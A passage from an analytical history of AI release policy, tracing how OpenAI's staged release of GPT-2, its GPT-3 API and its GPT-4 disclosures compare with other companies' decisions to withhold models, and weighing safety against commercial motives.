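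However, OpenAI is unlikely to have withheld GPT-2 to protect a product. It had nothing to sell in 2019. It published the two largest versions after Microsoft invested, when a company protecting an asset would have become more secretive. It had released the smallest version under a license that let anyone sell copies. In a 2025 interview, Sam Altman recalled that before launching its first commercial service, OpenAI had discussed building a chatbot but had not thought its models were good enough.

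Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. The November release does not settle the question, because a laboratory that wanted attention would have got it from the February announcement and lost nothing by publishing the weights later. MIT Technology Review wrote that OpenAI had "catapulted itself into the public eye" with GPT-2, and that some researchers dismissed the decision to withhold the model as a publicity stunt. The attention was valuable to OpenAI, which was about to raise money and hire, and the release strategy section of its blog post ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

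Cameron, however, said the staff had expected the reaction to be "awful". They also spent months on contracts, detection research and monitoring, which a publicity stunt would not have required. OpenAI most likely withheld GPT-2 for the reasons it gave and because it wanted to lead the debate. It benefited from the publicity but probably did not design the policy to produce it.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Ben Thompson listed the GPT-2 decision and the Microsoft investment together as departures from OpenAI's original vision. Altman replied that they were "pretty different". He said OpenAI had raised money because it needed to train much larger models. GPT-2, he said, was probably totally safe, but some of the staff had been very concerned and could not be sure. He thought the people who made the decision had great intentions, but he totally regretted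 some of the language OpenAI had used and understood why people had seen it as hype and fear-mongering.

Later in the interview, Thompson called the safety concerns in the GPT-2 announcement quaint and asked whether there was still any point in being so careful about releases. Altman agreed that "we were too conservative in the past", but added that a little caution is not a terrible principle when you don't know the risks. He was talking about OpenAI's releases in general, not only GPT-2.

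Altman had an interest in defending his company's motives, so his account is only weak evidence of them. His admission of excessive caution was also convenient, because he hinted in the same interview that OpenAI would soon publish an open model. But Clark, who had left for a rival, made a similar judgment. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark comparing predictions about AI risk to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

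### The precedent OpenAI set

By the end of 2019, OpenAI had given other developers an example of a temporary delay that it explained and monitored. A company that withholds its model weights indefinitely is not fully following that example, even if it cites the same dangers.

GPT-2 became famous in February 2019, when OpenAI had named some possible harms and withheld the weights but had not committed to releasing anything more. Another company could copy those steps without the monitoring or eventual release that followed. OpenAI addressed a related problem in *Release Strategies*, which urged developers who share models privately to avoid conflicts of interest in commercial settings and not to put researchers with little computing power at too great a disadvantage. Within a year, OpenAI was in a commercial setting itself, selling access to GPT-3 and deciding who could use it.

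## Companies that followed OpenAI's lead, 2019 to 2020

Between May 2019 and February 2020, six companies besides OpenAI withheld all or part of an AI system. In each case the company, the press or OpenAI's staff attributed the decision to possible harm or bad publicity. These decisions came before OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 and more than two years before ChatGPT, so the race to sell chatbots cannot explain them.

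Shevlane's dissertation is the main source on these companies. The table's last column gives the reason for each decision and who supplied it. Cameron is the senior OpenAI employee who told Shevlane how the GPT-2 decision came about.

| System | Date | What the company withheld | Reason, and who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 | May 2019 | Weights of a larger model | Matching OpenAI's schedule (company) |
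| Facebook's Pluribus, a poker program | July 2019 | The model | Online players could cheat with it (press report) |
| AI21's HAIM | August 2019 | Larger versions | Following OpenAI's lead (company) |
| NVIDIA's Megatron | August 2019 | Weights | Avoiding bad publicity (Cameron) |
| Microsoft's DialoGPT | November 2019 | Code for generating replies | Occasional toxic output (company) |
| Google's Meena | January 2020 | Weights and a public demonstration | Safety and bias (company) |
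| Microsoft's Turing-NLG | February 2020 | Weights | Risks of text generation (Cameron) |

### Companies that named OpenAI

Hugging Face was publicly committed to open-source AI, and its product at the time was a conversational AI system. It trained its own version of GPT-2 soon after OpenAI's announcement. In May 2019 it wrote that it was "aligning [itself] with OpenAI in not releasing a bigger model until they do." An employee gave Shevlane two further reasons, neither related to danger. Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that releasing a large version first would have been unfair to OpenAI, and it expected OpenAI to release the full model soon anyway.

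The Israeli company AI21 limited the release of its text generator HAIM even though it disputed the danger. In its announcement, AI21 said that people overemphasized the risk of fake news compared with the benefits of better and more efficient writing. It also doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. But it said it respected the colleagues who had thought hard about these issues and was "following their lead regarding release policy for now." According to OpenAI's August 2019 timeline, AI21 released only a 345-million-parameter version, the same size as the versions of GPT-2 and similar models already public.

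AI21's decision is the clearest sign that a norm was spreading, because the company did not share the belief behind it. AI21 announced that the risk was exaggerated, which it would hardly have done if it were using safety as an excuse to keep a valuable model to itself.

These two companies also come close to being evidence against the market explanation. They withheld models early and took their stated reason from GPT-2. However, both tied their restraint to OpenAI's, which ended when OpenAI published the full model that November. They copied a delay of a few months, which is very different from the permanent secrecy that the normalization claim is meant to explain.

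### Quieter decisions at larger companies

The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2 had. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) lists the code and the training and evaluation tools among the published materials, but not the weights. Cameron told Shevlane that NVIDIA had withheld the weights to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings.

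Cameron thought this was part of a wider change, saying, "We've changed the press dynamics." In Cameron's account, a company ten years earlier could present any new AI system as purely good news. OpenAI had since talked about the dangers so loudly and for so long that those dangers had "entered the incentive structure" of other companies.

According to the normalization claim, a safety justification makes secrecy easier for a company. If Cameron was right, GPT-2 influenced other companies differently, by making openness riskier. Newspapers might now write about a company that published a powerful text generator. A company that feared such coverage could withhold a model without believing it was dangerous or wanting to keep it from rivals. It would also have little reason to explain itself, and Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook made their decisions quietly.

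Microsoft withheld very little of DialoGPT, a chatbot model based on GPT-2's design. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained it on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. They released the model and the training code, but not the code that turns the model's predictions into replies, because of "occasional toxic outputs". This kept Microsoft from distributing a ready-made chatbot that could be offensive, but it would barely have slowed anyone who wanted one. Other programmers could easily write the missing code, and one of the researchers linked to outside versions on the project's own page.

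Microsoft also had its own reason to worry about toxic replies. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users goaded into posting offensive messages. Microsoft withdrew it and apologized in March 2016, three years before GPT-2. The caution over DialoGPT fits Microsoft's experience with Tay better than it fits OpenAI's warnings about fake news and spam.

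Microsoft also had no obvious commercial motive for the omission, since the system it gave away, DialoGPT, was better than PersonalityChat, an older system it already used in its cloud services. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two, human judges found DialoGPT's reply more relevant 72 percent of the time.

Microsoft's decision on Turing-NLG is harder to interpret. The model had 17 billion parameters, many more than GPT-2, and Microsoft did not share the weights. Cameron, who was in contact with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and may have known the reason, attributed this to concern about the risks of text generation. But Microsoft had by then invested in OpenAI and so had a growing commercial interest in large language models, which could have been a second motive even if Cameron was right.

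Google trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, on social media conversations. Google said in its blog post that it was not releasing a demonstration for outside researchers because safety and bias were a key focus. It was still weighing the risks and benefits of publishing the weights, and might do so within months. Of these cases, Meena best fits the normalization claim, because a large company with obvious uses for a chatbot cited safety and set no firm date for release. But the passage that Shevlane quotes does not mention OpenAI, and a company could worry about a biased chatbot without being influenced by GPT-2.

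Pluribus has the weakest connection to GPT-2. It played poker at a superhuman level, and a press report said that Facebook withheld it because people could use it to cheat in online games. That danger was specific and easy to foresee, so Facebook did not need OpenAI's example. Facebook researchers and colleagues at Harvard also trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters for a June 2019 paper on detecting machine-written text, but did not publish the model. Shevlane reports no reason for that decision. They may have withheld it out of habit, since most AI papers earlier in the decade came without code.

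### The dinner of March 2019

OpenAI also tried to persuade other companies directly. In early March 2019, a few weeks after announcing GPT-2, it organized a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and other organizations together to discuss AI policy. The guests, who were AI researchers and corporate managers, discussed whether company laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them, but did not reach agreement.

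One dinner guest had recently designed a major company laboratory's pre-publication review. A Partnership on AI employee, whom Shevlane calls Lennon, said this guest left keen to look into adding a check for malicious uses. OpenAI's concern could plausibly have entered another company's rules this way, but an intention to look into a check is only slight evidence that the company adopted one.

Shevlane argues that companies could adopt such a norm more easily than universities. Company laboratories already reviewed papers internally and could block them. They also employed policy staff, lawyers and publicists, whose jobs gave them reasons to worry about a risky release. A doctoral student in Europe told Shevlane that a company paying a researcher $200,000 a year can simply ask them to follow its rules. Universities have little such power. At one large AI conference in 2020, more than half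 of the papers came only from academic institutions.

### Grover and CTRL

Two groups argued that publishing text generators was safer than withholding them. The first was the Grover team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. Its lead author, Zellers, argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that a program that writes fake news can, with some further training, detect it. Grover could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97 percent accuracy, and it recognized 96 percent of GPT-2's articles without having trained on them. Researchers therefore needed the generator's weights to build such detectors.

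Zellers also thought the immediate danger was small. A propagandist needs articles that stay on message, and Grover still required a lot of human labor to produce them. The largest version cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could afford to build something bigger.

That last point also weakens the case for detection, because a detector based on Grover might fail against a larger model. Even against Grover's own text, the detector's accuracy was well below the 99.9 percent that OpenAI thought a working detector would probably need. Shevlane adds that the team published its largest detector, an adapted version of the generator, and that an attacker might have been able to turn it back into a generator.

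Despite this argument, the Grover team did not at first publish its largest generator. It sent the weights to more than 30 research teams that applied, and Zellers wrote that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this arrangement. He told Shevlane that the screening consisted of looking up each applicant's name online. He had held the model back from the public because releasing it at once might "rub people the wrong way", and some researchers he had spoken to considered such models dangerous. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Like AI21, the Grover team changed what it published without accepting OpenAI's view of the risk. It released the largest generator in September 2019, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2.

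Salesforce published every version of CTRL without delay in September 2019, including one with 1.63 billion parameters. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) described that model in *CTRL* as the largest publicly released language model to date. CTRL was easier to direct than GPT-2. A user could type an invented CNN web address containing a date and a topic, and the model would write a matching article. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use for deception, and CTRL removed much of that difficulty.

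Salesforce explained at length why it released its model. It appealed to openness and replication as scientific values and argued that scientists' self-imposed moratoriums had a poor record. Before the release, its researchers tried to imagine malicious uses and asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review the plan. They published a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and asked users to email them about how they were using the model.

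Three of the researchers, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), developed the objection to self-restraint in a companion paper, *Pretrained AI Models*. They argued that AI laboratories compete for the top score on shared tests, and that people caught up in such a contest cannot be expected to judge its risks objectively. OpenAI, they added, had limited only the distribution of its results and was still pursuing them. They also wrote that knowing something is possible often spurs innovation more than a detailed description does.

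This is a good argument for giving outsiders a say, but it is weaker as a defense of what Salesforce did, because the Partnership on AI could advise the company but could not stop it. The researchers did not contact OpenAI's policy team before publishing.

The length of Salesforce's explanation is evidence that the norm was changing. In early 2019, developers were expected to defend withholding a model, but not publishing one. Seven months later, when Salesforce published a large text generator, it listed its precautions and devoted a section of its paper to the ethics of publishing the model. Salesforce rejected OpenAI's decision but accepted that it had to address possible harm.

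### Why sellers of chips and computing wanted replications

Like Google, other sellers of computing power had interests that conflicted with OpenAI's attempt to slow the spread of models like GPT-2. Programmers adapt the code for training a large model to one kind of chip and have to rewrite it to use another, so anyone who builds on existing code will find it easiest to use the same chips. A published replication of GPT-2 could therefore bring a chip seller customers for years.

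Grover and CTRL were trained on Google's chips, as were the student replications of GPT-2. The Grover and CTRL papers both include thanks to Google's chip team for its help.

NVIDIA responded with Megatron, a model that was difficult to train because it did not fit in the memory of a single chip. Shoeybi and colleagues split each layer of the model across several chips, which required only a few additions to PyTorch, a widely used programming tool. They trained the largest version on 512 NVIDIA chips and kept about three quarters of the efficiency of a single chip. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students behind OpenGPT-2, told Shevlane that a high school student could train such a model with this code and enough money.

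NVIDIA's publication policy makes commercial sense. Its research chief said in 2022 that part of its research arm "tries to drive demand for Nvidia products" by developing software that requires its chips. An OpenAI policy employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, pointed out that this gave NVIDIA a strong incentive to publish the training code and a weaker one to publish the weights. Someone who downloads finished weights does not need to rent hundreds of chips to train a model. By withholding the weights, NVIDIA avoided the headlines at almost no cost to its business. Its code still did more to spread the ability to build such models than the weights of any one model would have.

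Google had conflicting interests. Its researchers kept Meena private while its cloud business quietly helped people copy GPT-2. Both companies seem to have published what helped sell hardware and avoided what might make news. Chip sellers profited from openness, so the fear of bad press after GPT-2 mildly restrained them rather than giving them an excuse for secrecy they wanted.

### What the evidence supports

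Shevlane's evidence is unusually close to the events, but it has gaps where the normalization claim most needs support. Shevlane conducted the 42 interviews with 37 people, many of them found by sending bulk emails to people who had written conference papers. Most recipients did not reply, and those who did were probably more interested than average in risk and publication. Some interviewees seemed to treat Shevlane almost as a journalist and became defensive. Shevlane also could not interview the researchers behind Meena, DialoGPT, Turing-NLG and Pluribus. In April 2022, after completing a draft, Shevlane joined Google's DeepMind laboratory and later made additions for the examiners. The dissertation discloses this, and its account of Google's free computing is unflattering to Google.

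The accounts of Megatron and Turing-NLG come from Cameron, who worked for OpenAI and had helped plan the GPT-2 release partly to change how other laboratories behaved. Someone in that position would naturally see OpenAI's influence in a competitor's silence. Cameron may still be right, because a company that feared bad publicity would be unlikely to say so in a paper. More groups may also have followed OpenAI's lead than the public record shows, because some that told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2 may never have announced a model.

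The cases moderately support the second step of the normalization claim, that GPT-2 made the risk of harm an accepted reason for withholding a model. Hugging Face, AI21 and the Grover team all said publicly that they were following OpenAI or had drawn on its example, which is the best kind of evidence available. But they were only willing to defer for a few months to a laboratory that had raised a concern, which is narrower than the claim suggests. At least two of them thought the concern was exaggerated.

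The evidence is much weaker for the third step, that companies gave this reason for withholding models when withholding also served their business. Hugging Face and AI21 gained nothing obvious by waiting, Microsoft published almost all of DialoGPT, and NVIDIA profited from what it released. Google's Meena and Microsoft's Turing-NLG are the most likely exceptions, because both companies could expect to make money from large language models. But no evidence connects Google's stated reason to GPT-2, and Cameron's word is the only evidence connecting Microsoft's decision to safety.

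## GPT-3 in 2020: from delayed release to paid access

In June 2020, seven months after it finished releasing GPT-2, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an API for its new language model, GPT-3. Customers could send text to the model and receive text in return, but OpenAI never published the weights. The first reason it gave publicly for this choice was revenue.

GPT-3 worked much like GPT-2, but its largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. It could pick up a task from an instruction and an example or two. A user could ask for French translations, give "loutre de mer" for "sea otter" as an example, and then type "cheese" to get "fromage". According to Shevlane, people generally could not tell its fake news articles from real ones, so the misuse OpenAI had feared in 2019 had become easier.

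### The delayed paper

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, well after training the model. Cameron told Shevlane, "We delayed the paper," but added that a few months "doesn't really count". Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, puts the delay at about four months.

Cameron attributed the delay to concerns about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the wide-ranging abilities of a human, and did not mention fake news or spam. Some researchers feared the paper would show everyone that making models bigger was a clear route to AGI. OpenAI's staff took this fear seriously enough to write what Cameron called "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and with few samples of the model's writing. OpenAI did not announce the paper with a blog post.

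This reasoning is closer to Sutskever's 2016 email about hard takeoffs than to the GPT-2 announcement, so OpenAI might well have delayed the paper without GPT-2. In early 2020, competition for scientific credit was pushing OpenAI to publish sooner. Cameron recalled the strain of waiting while another group might publish first, which would have been "really costly".

When the paper did appear, it described the methods in detail, but OpenAI withheld the weights and the training code. Connor Leahy, by then a full-time language model researcher, thought this was the wrong way round. He told Shevlane that nearly all the damage was done "the moment the paper was published", because it revealed how reliably models improve with size.

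### From internal tool to product

The API began around January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own staff. Cameron said researchers had noticed that they discovered more about their large models when more colleagues could try them. People soon realized that the tool might be good enough to sell. Cameron said OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave it "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and that showing it could do so would also help the relationship.

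Robin, from OpenAI's policy staff, described the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". This is compatible with Cameron's account of where the tool came from, in which convenience came first and money second, because Robin was describing what the tool was useful for. But Robin was offering an interpretation ("I see the idea of putting things behind an API as..."), while Cameron was recounting events.

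The product also drew attention to GPT-3, despite the effort to keep it quiet. In July, *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* described OpenAI as "drip-feeding" access to selected applicants ahead of a commercial launch. Early users posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and Google searches for the model peaked that month, almost two months after the paper came out.

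### How the API worked

OpenAI first offered the API as a private test, free for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). By early 2022, anyone in an approved country could sign up, and roughly 10,000 words from the largest model cost a dollar.

Developers had to pass a review before launching an application. OpenAI asked them how risky the application was, who would use it and how freely users could generate text. It banned uses such as spam, harassment and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. Staff sometimes logged in to a customer's application to test it. They also built programs to scan the output, because by March 2021 GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day.

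Under staged release, OpenAI could only decide when to publish a whole model, and it could not take the model back once people had downloaded it. With the API, it could allow one use and forbid another, and change its mind later. In April 2021, for example, OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. The game's makers added a filter at OpenAI's request, and players complained that it blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

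The monitoring had limits. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, had a doctoral student with access to GPT-3 run his prompts, then posted the results as self-help articles under a blog's name. One reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. Porr chose to stop after two weeks; OpenAI had not intervened. The articles looked harmless, and OpenAI could not tell from the text alone that readers would believe a person had written them.

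OpenAI needed the same control over access to charge customers and to block misuse. By default, it also showed users only the model's five most likely next words, which Shevlane presumes was meant to stop them from training a copy on the output. A copy would not have been bound by OpenAI's rules and would have competed with its product. The API's design is therefore not evidence of which motive was stronger.

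### The three reasons OpenAI gave

In the questions and answers published with the API, OpenAI (2020) gave "three main reasons" for not open-sourcing the models.

1. Selling the technology would help pay for OpenAI's research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except big companies could have used the weights. An API would make them available to smaller businesses.
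3. OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily. It called an API "inherently safer" than an open release, because it could not adjust access to a model it had already given away.

OpenAI last updated the page in September 2020, but it did not add the safety reason in response to criticism. VentureBeat's launch report, *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, had already quoted that reason and also mentioned the aim of covering costs.

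The second reason was true of the largest model, which Leahy estimated would need hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the API also offered smaller GPT-3 models, which would have been cheaper to run and closer in ability to the GPT-2 model already online. A staged release would have started with those. OpenAI published none of them, and the revenue from selling access explains this better than the models' size or the risk of misuse.

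OpenAI's answer counts against the fourth and fifth steps of the normalization claim, that a safety justification spared companies the harm of citing commercial reasons. More than two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI had a safety justification ready and still gave a commercial one first. It evidently did not expect the admission to do it much harm.

However, OpenAI may not have listed its reasons in order of importance, and it presented revenue favorably, as money for safety research. A company without a charitable mission would have found that harder to do. Because OpenAI gave all three reasons together, we also can't tell from the launch how people would have reacted to the commercial reason alone.

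### The reaction, and Microsoft's license

Journalists immediately noticed the contrast with 2019. Wired's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) summed up the new pitch as "Pay us to put it to work in your business." Hern's Guardian article, *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous* (2020), described the API as "a rentable version" of something OpenAI had once thought too dangerous to release. This was slightly unfair, since the tool OpenAI had withheld was GPT-2, which anyone could download by then. But it shows that the earlier warning helped reporters accuse OpenAI of commercialism instead of protecting it from that charge.

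Customers were less troubled. By September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API.

On 22 September, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products, and in the same post discussed democratizing AI. OpenAI (2020) announced the deal without using the word "exclusive" and said that API customers would not be affected. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), Microsoft gained the right to build commercial products from OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI kept that right too, so the license was exclusive only in a limited sense. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that access to the technology had been central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. An exclusive license would have been worth little if OpenAI had published the weights, so the deal gave OpenAI a second commercial reason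 to withhold them.

OpenAI did not offer a safety reason for the license, so the deal is the closest thing in 2020 to a test of a purely commercial arrangement. Criticism was sharper than in June. *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) said in its subheading that a laboratory meant to help humanity was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world." Musk tweeted that the deal seemed "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

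The deal may also have cost OpenAI some money. According to Courthouse News, Musk testified that he stopped paying OpenAI's rent in 2020 because the license had destroyed his trust in Altman. Musk was suing OpenAI, so he had a motive to say this. He also testified that Altman had later reassured him, which is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of trust.

This gives some support to the fifth step, because secrecy without a safety justification did draw more anger. But people may have objected mainly to Microsoft being the one to benefit, and they might have been just as angry if OpenAI had cited safety while licensing the model to Microsoft alone. OpenAI kept both the license and the API, so the criticism was not enough to change what it withheld.

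Several safety researchers also left OpenAI in late 2020, including Dario Amodei, who founded the rival company Anthropic. Outsiders often assumed that commercial pressure had driven the group away and cited the API as an example, although Shevlane notes that the researchers had not criticized OpenAI publicly. A summary of Hao's book reports that safety staff had worried about releasing the API because GPT-3 was good at writing code, and that managers largely overruled their later requests for tighter controls. If that is right, the staff thought OpenAI was sharing too much, and they did not leave because of secrecy.

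### Why nobody could quickly copy GPT-3

Students had copied GPT-2 within about six months, but GPT-3 took more than 100 times as much computation to train. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million (plausibly $5 million to $33 million), and that the total was about $49 million including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. Collecting the training text cost far less, and most of the necessary ideas were public. The main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was therefore getting enough computing power, followed by having the skill to use it.

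Leahy encountered both problems. He had refused to publish his copy of GPT-2, but he now wanted researchers to be able to study GPT-3. He helped lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group trying to replicate it. He told Shevlane that GPT-2 generally fit on a single chip, whereas a model of GPT-3's size had to be split across many machines. Google again donated computing power but could not spare enough, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up.

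CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin mining company moving into cloud computing, then offered to let EleutherAI train a model on its hardware and give the model away, in return for testing the hardware. As with GPT-2, a seller of computing power had a commercial reason to support openness. But a worldwide chip shortage delayed CoreWeave's orders, and the largest model EleutherAI had released by February 2022 was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

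| Open model | Time after the GPT-3 paper | Parameters | Who could download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's first large model | About a year | 6 billion | Anyone |
| EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 months | 20 billion | Anyone |
| Meta's OPT-175B | 23 months | 175 billion | Researchers, with Meta's approval |
| BigScience's BLOOM | About two years | Similar to GPT-3 | Anyone |

Meta was the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta's final training run cost only $1.7 million, largely because chips had improved. BigScience, a large research collaboration, produced the language model BLOOM. In mid-November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT launched, Rethink Priorities was 90 percent confident that no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3.

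Cameron had expected GPT-3's lead to last "a year, at best". It lasted roughly twice as long, which is a large part of why OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for months and GPT-3 indefinitely. If students had been able to publish a copy of GPT-3 by Christmas 2020, customers would have had less reason to pay OpenAI, and its rules against misuse would have been easy to avoid. High training costs made secrecy effective and also left OpenAI with bills that it said it needed revenue to pay. Neither effect depended on how attitudes to secrecy had changed since GPT-2.

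### Would the API have looked the same without GPT-2?

Several people at OpenAI saw the API as a continuation of GPT-2. Hao's *Empire of AI* reports that Amodei argued that, given the dangers OpenAI had warned about with GPT-2, it should build a larger model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. Altman agreed. In its Q&A about the API, OpenAI addressed how it would handle misuse, given what it had said about GPT-2. It replied that misuse is hard to prevent once a model is open source and that it could now approve customers individually. In a later submission to a US government agency, OpenAI described GPT-3 as the next time after GPT-2 that it "faced the question of how to release" a model.

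Companies already commonly sold software this way, however. Fortune (2020) compared the new service to language tools that Amazon and Google sold through APIs. Uber and other companies had long paid to use Google Maps without seeing the navigation software behind it. Robin acknowledged that the situation differed from 2019, when OpenAI had broken with the habits of researchers. Because the API was a commercial service, Robin said, "there's a less clear precedent that we're breaking." In December 2020 Brockman told Tech Brew that GPT-3 with its API was OpenAI's first general-purpose system that was "immediately commercially valuable", so the company did not need a precedent for charging for it (*On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*, 2020).

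OpenAI would therefore probably have withheld GPT-3's weights even if it had published GPT-2 in full on the first day. It needed money, Microsoft wanted privileged access, and few people could have run the largest model themselves. GPT-2 more likely influenced the conditions of access, such as the slow opening to new users, the review of each application and the monitoring. Robin believed that few companies with APIs reviewed their customers' products so closely. GPT-2 may not have been essential even to these conditions, since OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety concerns would restrict what it published.

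AI21 and the Canadian company Cohere then copied the arrangement, training similar models, selling access through APIs and adopting usage rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane found that AI21's terms of use repeatedly linked the company's own name to OpenAI's Charter, apparently by mistake. AI21 had also followed OpenAI's lead on GPT-2, but by the time it copied OpenAI again, OpenAI had shown that a company could earn money by keeping its weights private.

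## GPT-4 and o1: safety and competition given as joint reasons

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but told researchers how it had built the model. When it announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it withheld that information too, citing both competition and safety. It gave the same two reasons in September 2024 for hiding the reasoning text of its o1 model.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long, including a "system card" about the model's risks. Much of it consists of test results. For example, GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor scored in the bottom tenth.

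In a few lines, OpenAI said that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it had trained the model on public and licensed data and then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. The company did not disclose the model's size or other design details, the chips and amount of computation it used, how it assembled the training data, or its training method.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
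|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published over nine months | Withheld | Withheld |
| Number of parameters | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Training method | Described | Described in detail | Outlined only |
| Training data | Described, with a portion published | Described | "Public" and "licensed" |

OpenAI even withheld the amount of computation from its graphs. It reported accurately predicting GPT-4's final error score from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computation. It published the form of the equation but not its constants, and it scaled the graphs so that GPT-4's computation equaled 1. Rivals could learn that such predictions work without learning how much computation GPT-4 had needed.

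OpenAI attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It listed competition first and gave both reasons for every omitted detail, so readers could not tell whether it thought revealing the number of chips, for example, would be dangerous or would only help competitors such as Google.

OpenAI also did not explain how anyone could do harm with the details it withheld about GPT-4. In 2019 the risk from release had been clear, because someone with the weights of the larger GPT-2 models could have used them to write fake news. The GPT-4 system card discusses disinformation, cyberattacks and many other dangers, but most of these come from using the model, which does not require knowing details such as its parameter count, and OpenAI was already selling access to it.

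OpenAI acknowledged that transparency had scientific value. It planned to give more details to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh that value against competition and safety. But it did not commit to publishing anything later, whereas it had eventually released the full GPT-2 model.

### Which reason mattered more

Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in an interview published the next day that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side." In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent quotes him as saying that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same. Sutskever expected safety to become a more salient reason as models became more powerful and it became easy to do great harm with them.

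Sutskever ranked the two reasons the same way when he spoke to Fortune. *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023) reports that OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that Sutskever again described safety as a reason for limiting information in the future.

When The Verge asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, open-sourcing it made no sense, and he expected everyone to find this obvious within a few years. This safety argument concerned systems that did not yet exist. The reversal was also smaller than it sounded, because he had told his co-founders in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

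Sutskever therefore defended closed AI in general on safety grounds but said the GPT-4 report left out information mainly because of competition. He could easily have emphasized safety in both interviews, because OpenAI had just published a long document about GPT-4's dangers.

### What the critics objected to

Most early reactions were negative, according to Vincent. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, wrote one of the most widely shared. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) argued that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge its biases and decide where not to use it. He told The Verge that he would not trust a self-driving car trained without any experience of snow. On this view, withholding the training data made GPT-4 less safe.

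Sutskever partly agreed. He told The Verge that if more people studied such models, "we would learn more about them, and that would be good", and said OpenAI gave some research institutions access for this purpose. But access to a finished model does not reveal its training data, which Schmidt wanted to see.

Other critics objected less to the secrecy than to how OpenAI presented itself. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that OpenAI had "every right" to stop others from copying its models. He objected that it was "masquerading as research" by publishing something that looked like an academic paper but that nobody could check. Walid Magdy, a fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, tweeted that he did not mind OpenAI sharing no technical details but that it should rename itself ClosedAI (Fortune, 2023).

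Some critics did not believe the safety reason. Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, as saying OpenAI was "just protecting their place in the market." Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University found it ironic that this secrecy had started with a company founded on openness rather than "a company like Apple".

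Schmidt also suspected a legal motive. Artists were suing Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion, which it had trained on a public dataset. Anyone could search that dataset for their own pictures, but OpenAI kept GPT-4's training data private. Sutskever told The Verge that the reason was much the same as for withholding the number of parameters, because "training data is technology". He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out that the data included pirated material. Fear of lawsuits would explain why OpenAI withheld the data, but not why it withheld the model's size or the number of chips. Neither the normalization claim nor the market explanation covers this motive.

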